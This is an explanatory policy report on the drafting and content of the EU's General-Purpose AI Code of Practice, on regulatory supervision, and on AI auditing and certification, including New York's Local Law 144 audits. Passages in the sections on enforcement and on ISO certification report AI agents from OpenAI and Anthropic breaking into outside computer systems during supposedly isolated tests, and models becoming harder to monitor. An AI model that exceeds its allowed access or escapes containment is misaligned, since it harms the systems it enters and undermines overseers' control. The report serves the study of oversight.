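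### How thirteen experts wrote the Code

The AI Office chose 13 outside experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

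Outsiders could follow this process much more easily than the work of the standards committee JTC 21. They knew who was writing the Code, could read each draft, and could often find out why the experts had changed something. For example, the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required a company to send the AI Office the same safety report that its own managers used to decide on a release. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dropped this rule. It explains that some respondents, whom it does not name, had warned that the rule would lead company lawyers to demand strict approval before staff could research a risk.

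The experts also held separate workshops for model providers. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code.

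The complaints continued in June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting drew to a close (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, 2025). According to Kroet (*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025), campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting.

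The experts had good reason to consult the companies, which know what tests are feasible and have to carry them out. But the other participants did not hear the companies' arguments, so they could not answer them. The Commission could have reduced this problem by publishing a record of the workshops.

### What is a "systemic risk"?

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition does not settle how large a "significant" impact is, or when a risk is "specific" to advanced models. The experts addressed these questions partly by listing risks that every signatory must treat as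 systemic.

| Version | Risks on the compulsory list |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research now part of loss of human oversight |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to an optional list |
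| Final Code, July 2025 | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

The dispute over discrimination depends on the word "specific". Small, old models can discriminate too, so a strict reader may conclude that discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities. The digital rights group CDT considered this reading too narrow, and its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Civil society participants made a similar argument in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), citing an international scientific report on AI safety that treats discrimination as an established harm. Bengio had chaired both that report and one of the Code's working groups.

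After the experts narrowed the term, members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in March 2025 and accused them of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The second draft had noted that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that don't sign, so the list might belong in official guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so a voluntary text now contains the most detailed interpretation of a term in binding law.

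The final Code is a partial compromise. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that a company must also look for systemic risks beyond the four on the list. It must consider examples such as discrimination, privacy and sexual images of children. But the company decides which of them are systemic, and one of the tests is still whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The company can therefore consider discrimination and then drop it, which the second draft did not allow. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems may protect someone a recruitment tool rejects, but not before December 2027.

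### What a company defines, justifies and shows

The Code requires each signatory to have a safety framework, much like the ones companies had already written for themselves. It adds rules about what the framework must contain and who gets to read it.

| Task | What the Code requires | What the company still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Measurable levels of capability for each of the four listed risks, including one the model has not reached, and a safety margin | Where the levels lie and how wide the margin is |
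| Justify | Why these levels keep the risk acceptable, why the company went ahead, and when its reasoning would no longer hold | How much risk is acceptable |
| Show the AI Office | The complete framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by its release, with test results and random samples | Which tests to use, if they are at least "state-of-the-art" |

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", but it sets the criteria for acceptability itself. Under the second draft, companies would have defined their risk levels, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the final text has no such scale. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions, much as banks did when they used their own models to assess identical portfolios.

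CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the requirement to set the criteria in advance offers some protection, because a company cannot easily move the limit just before a release. The protection is fairly weak, since a company may approve its framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on the market and may revise it later, though it must record how and why.

The Code's glossary gives the industry some influence over other terms too. Many of the measures have to be "appropriate", and one way to meet that standard is to follow "best practice", which the glossary defines as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. Lauren Edelman described a similar process in American employment law, in which employers' own procedures became evidence of compliance. But the glossary also requires an appropriate measure to be suitable for reducing the risk, which the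 AI Office could use to reject a common but ineffective method.

Companies can release a model without the AI Office approving it or their framework. Under the first draft, companies would have specified when a decision needed input or authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office. Under the final Code, they state only whether and how outside input influences the decision. The Code therefore falls short of John Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", in which a regulator approves each company's rules before they take effect.

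### Did the clause on outside testing get stronger?

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, by testers such as the AI Office and other suitable evaluators. It did not define "sufficient", and the experts wrote that they had not yet decided who would qualify as an evaluator.

Industry bodies called the outside assessments in the third draft "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards as a whole were considerably weaker than in the first draft. But it welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

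The final clause is stronger than the first draft's in most respects. A company must use qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially or in any other way, and give them adequate access, information and time. For most risks and methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as an earlier one, with no higher scores on the relevant tests and no materially different dangers.
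- The company searched early, for example through a public call, and could not find a qualified evaluator. It must explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty.

One weakness of the first exception is that the company may have released the earlier model before the Code existed, so that model may never have gone through the Code's assessment. This matters less for the most advanced models, which usually do not qualify because they score higher than their predecessors. The second exception could matter more, because few organisations can test such models and the company judges who is qualified. The final clause also no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester.

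The publication clause became weaker. In the first draft, companies promised to publish their frameworks and safety reports, apart from sensitive details. In the final Code, they publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office therefore receives far more information than the public does.

### Who signed, and what does signing achieve?

On 1 August 2025 the European Commission named 26 companies among the first signatories of its code of practice (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act, but have to show their compliance in another way.

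The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the national governments, have declared the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity because under the Act only harmonised standards can do that. A signatory gets more certainty than a company that invents its own method, but the AI Office can still decide that following the Code was not enough.

The drafters described the Code as a possible "bridge" to harmonised standards for these models. By 21 October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard for high-risk systems took more than three years from request to listing, so companies will probably rely on the Code for some time. Its wording therefore matters even for developers that refused to sign. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the European think tank interface,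 treats the Code as an indication of how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

### How Commitment 8 became a checklist

The Act requires developers to manage systemic risks, but the article that imposes this duty does not specify who in a company should do so. The first draft of the Code contained two short clauses, one giving executives responsibility and resources for systemic risk and the other doing the same for the board. In the final Code, these grew into Commitment 8, which divides the work into four responsibilities. The Code presumes that a company has allocated them properly if it does the following:

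- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, who does not run research or products, supports and monitors them.
- Somebody such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

Even this was not specific enough. On 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the question "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?" The report examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the commitment, and compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for companies and a detailed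 checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

A checklist makes the commitment easier to inspect. An official can ask who monitors risk and find out whether the same person also has to get the next product out on time. But the commitment is still a process requirement, and a company can meet it by appointing an excellent risk officer whose advice it ignores.

The companies also help interpret the Code. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed safety, systemic risk and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Consistency is useful, but people outside the group need to scrutinise any interpretations that the regulator and the companies agree on.

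### Can the Code require less than the Act?

The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on how much energy their models consume, but the Code appears to exempt them in certain circumstances. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption for missing energy data violated the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*).

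Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to correct the Code. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). According to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to explain the energy exemption and why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the Code general validity across the EU. The inquiry was still open in spring 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

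If the Commission is right, it has less control over individual clauses in the Code than in a harmonised standard. It can list a standard with restrictions, but it would have to accept or reject the whole Code, even if only one clause were faulty. But the AI Office organised the drafting and could have objected to the exemption before the text was final, so the Commission's answer does not fully explain the exemption.

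### Questions about the break-ins

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By that August, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had begun to disclose similar incidents.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these requests from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, which quoted a Commission spokesperson.

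Both companies had signed the Code before the incidents, which happened at a stage of development that the Code covers on paper. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's development and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out. OpenAI's own framework, by contrast, tied its main safeguards to outside release and large-scale internal use. The Code also requires companies to analyze the causes of a serious cybersecurity breach and to submit a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Commission's questions could mean that it found the companies' reports incomplete, or they could be an ordinary follow-up.

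An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarised, argued that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. They also urged the Commission to follow up its questions, if necessary, by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and ordering removal from the market.

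Such checks require staff. When the Code appeared, the experts who had written its safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI and considering what they meant for the office's work.

### What did supervision add?

The clearest gain is that a company can no longer drop a listed risk by revising its own policy. The Code probably explains why OpenAI, which had dropped persuasion, later added harmful manipulation to its rules. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would change companies' practices, and it seems to have been right on this point. But this is a change to written rules, and it is harder to tell whether OpenAI's models now manipulate people less.

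Supervision also meant that a regulator with legal powers would read the frameworks. Like the Seoul commitments, the Code makes no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. A company seeking one would have to make its case to the AI Office, which can reject it and use its powers under the Act. The public cannot easily judge how strict the AI Office is, because companies send it their full justifications but publish at most a summary.

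Supervision did not produce a common limit on risk. Companies decided how much danger was acceptable before the Code, and they still make the first decision under it. The AI Office could change this by rejecting a company's threshold and publishing its reasons, which would give every other developer a more precise idea of what "acceptable" means.

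## What do auditors and certifiers of AI check?

The AI Office can question a few large developers directly, but no authority could examine every recruitment tool and credit-scoring system on the market. Governments therefore rely partly on auditors, who need four things:

- a criterion that a company can fail
- access to the evidence, such as test results, staff and the system itself
- independence from the company
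- a consequence for a company that fails

Accountants who audit a listed company usually compare its accounts with rules the company did not write, can ask its bank to confirm the balances, may not own its shares, and can damage its share price with a bad report. AI auditors often have no clear standard to check against. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that American and European laws require audits of AI but often don't clearly define what an audit is.

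Suppose a company promises "appropriate" human oversight of its recruitment tool. An auditor could decide that recruiters must catch at least 70% of planted errors, and test whether they do. But the auditor would be making up that rule, and the company could hire a less demanding auditor next year. The auditor could instead check that the company has an oversight procedure and that recruiters signed the forms. That result would be easier to defend, because people rarely disagree about whether a form exists.

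### Certifying the management system

The European Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act because of how the standard treats risk, but companies still use it to reassure customers. ISO does not issue certificates, so a company hires a private certification body. The body's auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

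The company chooses what the certificate covers, which may be one product or one department. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as assessing a system's impact on people and recording where its data came from. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. It also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it decides that a recruitment tool may wrongly reject up to 10% of qualified applicants, an auditor can object when the company ignores a rate of 15%, but has little basis in the standard for insisting on a limit of 5%.

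Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate for how it manages AI risks. About a year and a half later, its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that Anthropic believed were isolated. The certificate did not guarantee that Anthropic would set up every test correctly, so the break-ins do not show that the certifier made a mistake. The standard does require a company to investigate such failures and correct their causes, and a later auditor can check whether it did. That check is useful, but the certificate does not prove to customers that a model is safe.

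### Which systems need a notified body?

Under the AI Act, the need for an outside examiner depends on the type of high-risk system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
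| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system |
| AI in products under EU safety law | Whoever that law requires, which for most diagnostic software is a notified body |

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that assesses its own recruitment tool checks its quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and registers the tool in an EU database. An authority can examine the documents later. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by outside certifiers' limited experience with such systems, and presents it as suitable for an initial phase.

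Notified bodies have strong formal powers. They can obtain the training and test data, and they must run their own tests if the provider's do not satisfy them. As a last resort, they can examine the model itself. The duty to test is an improvement on the breast implant case, in which TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to test PIP's implants. But a notified body still decides when it is satisfied, and the provider still chooses and pays it.

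Under the rule for biometric systems, if no harmonised standard exists, the notified body has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for a face-matching system. It has less reason than the provider to set a low level, but two notified bodies could set different levels, and the provider can choose which body to use.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's 2023 code of conduct had no reporting system at first. The OECD launched one in February 2025. Organisations answer a long questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as NTT and Fujitsu.

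The questions cover seven subjects, from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content. Respondents mostly describe their methods. For example, a company might say that it pays outsiders to attack its models before release, without saying how many attacks succeeded. The OECD's analysis of the first round found that many organisations tested their systems in several ways, but that methods of labelling AI-generated content were less developed.

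Neither the OECD nor anyone else verifies the companies' answers, and a company that answers badly, or not at all, faces no penalty under the framework. Publishing the answers still has some value, because employees, journalists and competitors can compare them with what the company does, and consumer law in some countries punishes misleading claims. But anyone making that comparison needs separate evidence of what the company does, which an auditor would normally collect.

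### Six companies hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

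| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

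The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to be audited against, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The auditors could help write the standards in January, but they would later be judging their own advice.

The companies appear to set the criteria. The White House calls the standards "internal" and has not announced an outside body to write or approve them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the controls should monitor the "alignment" of models in "critical areas" and ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The aim is easy to understand after the break-ins of summer 2026, but each company has to decide which areas are critical and what access it expects. A company could therefore meet the last requirement by counting more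 kinds of access as expected.

The accord resembles the rules for company accounts, which also combine internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, an American financial regulator, which may explain the resemblance. But companies don't write their own accounting standards, and a separate public board inspects the auditors of listed American companies. The commitments announced in December include neither independently written standards nor a public body to inspect the auditors.

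The accord also has no legal penalty. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Still, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

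An auditor with good access could still be useful before any standards exist. For example, an outsider could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring by comparing a list of training runs with a list of those monitored, and could have seen that the gap mattered without a definition of "alignment".

### What happened when New York made audits compulsory

The best-studied compulsory audits of AI are those required by New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

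Under Local Law 144, auditors have to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

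*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check on employers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers, which left them with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

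| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |

The sample was skewed towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The low numbers also do not prove that employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

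Two employers could therefore use the same tool to rank the same applicants, and only one might need an audit, because the other could claim that its recruiters give slightly more weight to the interview. An outsider cannot easily disprove this, since it depends on what recruiters do with the score. The EU's AI Act is stricter on this point and does not exempt a tool from the high-risk rules just because a person approves its rejections.

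Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not really cover its tool. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a violation. They could not determine what share of employers obeyed the law or whether it had reduced discrimination. The law did change the behaviour of at least one employer, which told the researchers that it no longer used such tools for jobs in New York City.

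### Why an employer might hide an audit

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several also had clients that had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

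Not publishing an audit may have been a rational choice for employers. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people suing. The law therefore gave employers with bad results the strongest reason not to publish them, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

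Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the Cornell result, because each audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if just one is low. All the low ratios were for race or for combinations of race and sex.

Even a formula left auditors room for interpretation. The city's rules compare each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Some had too little real data, so they used invented applicants, which the rules allow. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random, so the result depended little on how the tool treats people.

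The most serious problem was that in 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose that in the example above, another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women whom the tool rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 125 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 25 were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

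*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the city left much of the audit's design to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult because the law applies to employers, but most of them rent their tools from suppliers, who have the model and its training data.

### The state checks the city

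In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

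The city relied mainly on complaints but made it hard to complain. When the Comptroller's staff called the public hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Applicants who never received a notice would also be unlikely to know they had anything to complain about.

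The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the city was inspecting companies that had made some effort to comply, while a company that had published nothing faced little risk. *Null Compliance* partly blames the law, which it says gives the city no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely used it.

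The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, including better reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look systematically for noncompliant employers or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits when employers expect strict enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

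Enforcement may have become stricter since then. The department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive investigations and to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include prices and subscriptions, so it is too soon to know how much he will focus on employers.

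New York's experience is strong evidence against the design of its law, but much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general. The law set no minimum score, employers decided whether it covered them, and the city rarely looked for employers that did nothing to comply. A law with a minimum score and a clear list of covered tools would be a better test of whether audits reduce discrimination.

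### When the company pays its auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier, but the audited company can still choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who reports bad results risks losing the next contract. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that had published no failures and awarded passes on various standards even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. Its clients' tools may have been good, or clients with failures may not have published them.

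Some of the best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from an experiment by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. They studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

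For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

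AI regulators could copy some of this, but random assignment needs a large supply of qualified auditors. That may be possible for hiring tools, since Gerchick and colleagues found 11 firms auditing them. It would be harder for the most advanced models, which few organisations can test. For those models, a government laboratory could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, which requires fewer people than doing every audit itself. New York's Comptroller did a similar check on paper when it reviewed the same 32 companies as the city.

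Legislators could also stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. The United States did this for accountants in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from other work for Enron than from the audit. Under the accord of September 2026, such a rule would prevent a firm from designing Meta's internal controls and then auditing them. It would also exclude from the audit some of the few people who understand those controls well.

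These remedies make an auditor more willing to report a failure, but they do not define what counts as a failure. Gujarat's auditors could check emissions against a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. An equally honest auditor of an AI company's "minimum internal standards" can only report whether the company met the standards it chose, unless the auditor has the authority to call them too weak.

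Publishing the results would also make it harder for employers to hide bad audits. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would post them all on one website and keep the old ones available. At present, an employer can replace last year's report with a new one at the same web address. Under the proposal, an employer could still withhold a bad result. To prevent that, a city could require employers to register each audit before it begins, as drug companies register clinical trials, so that officials would know which results were missing.
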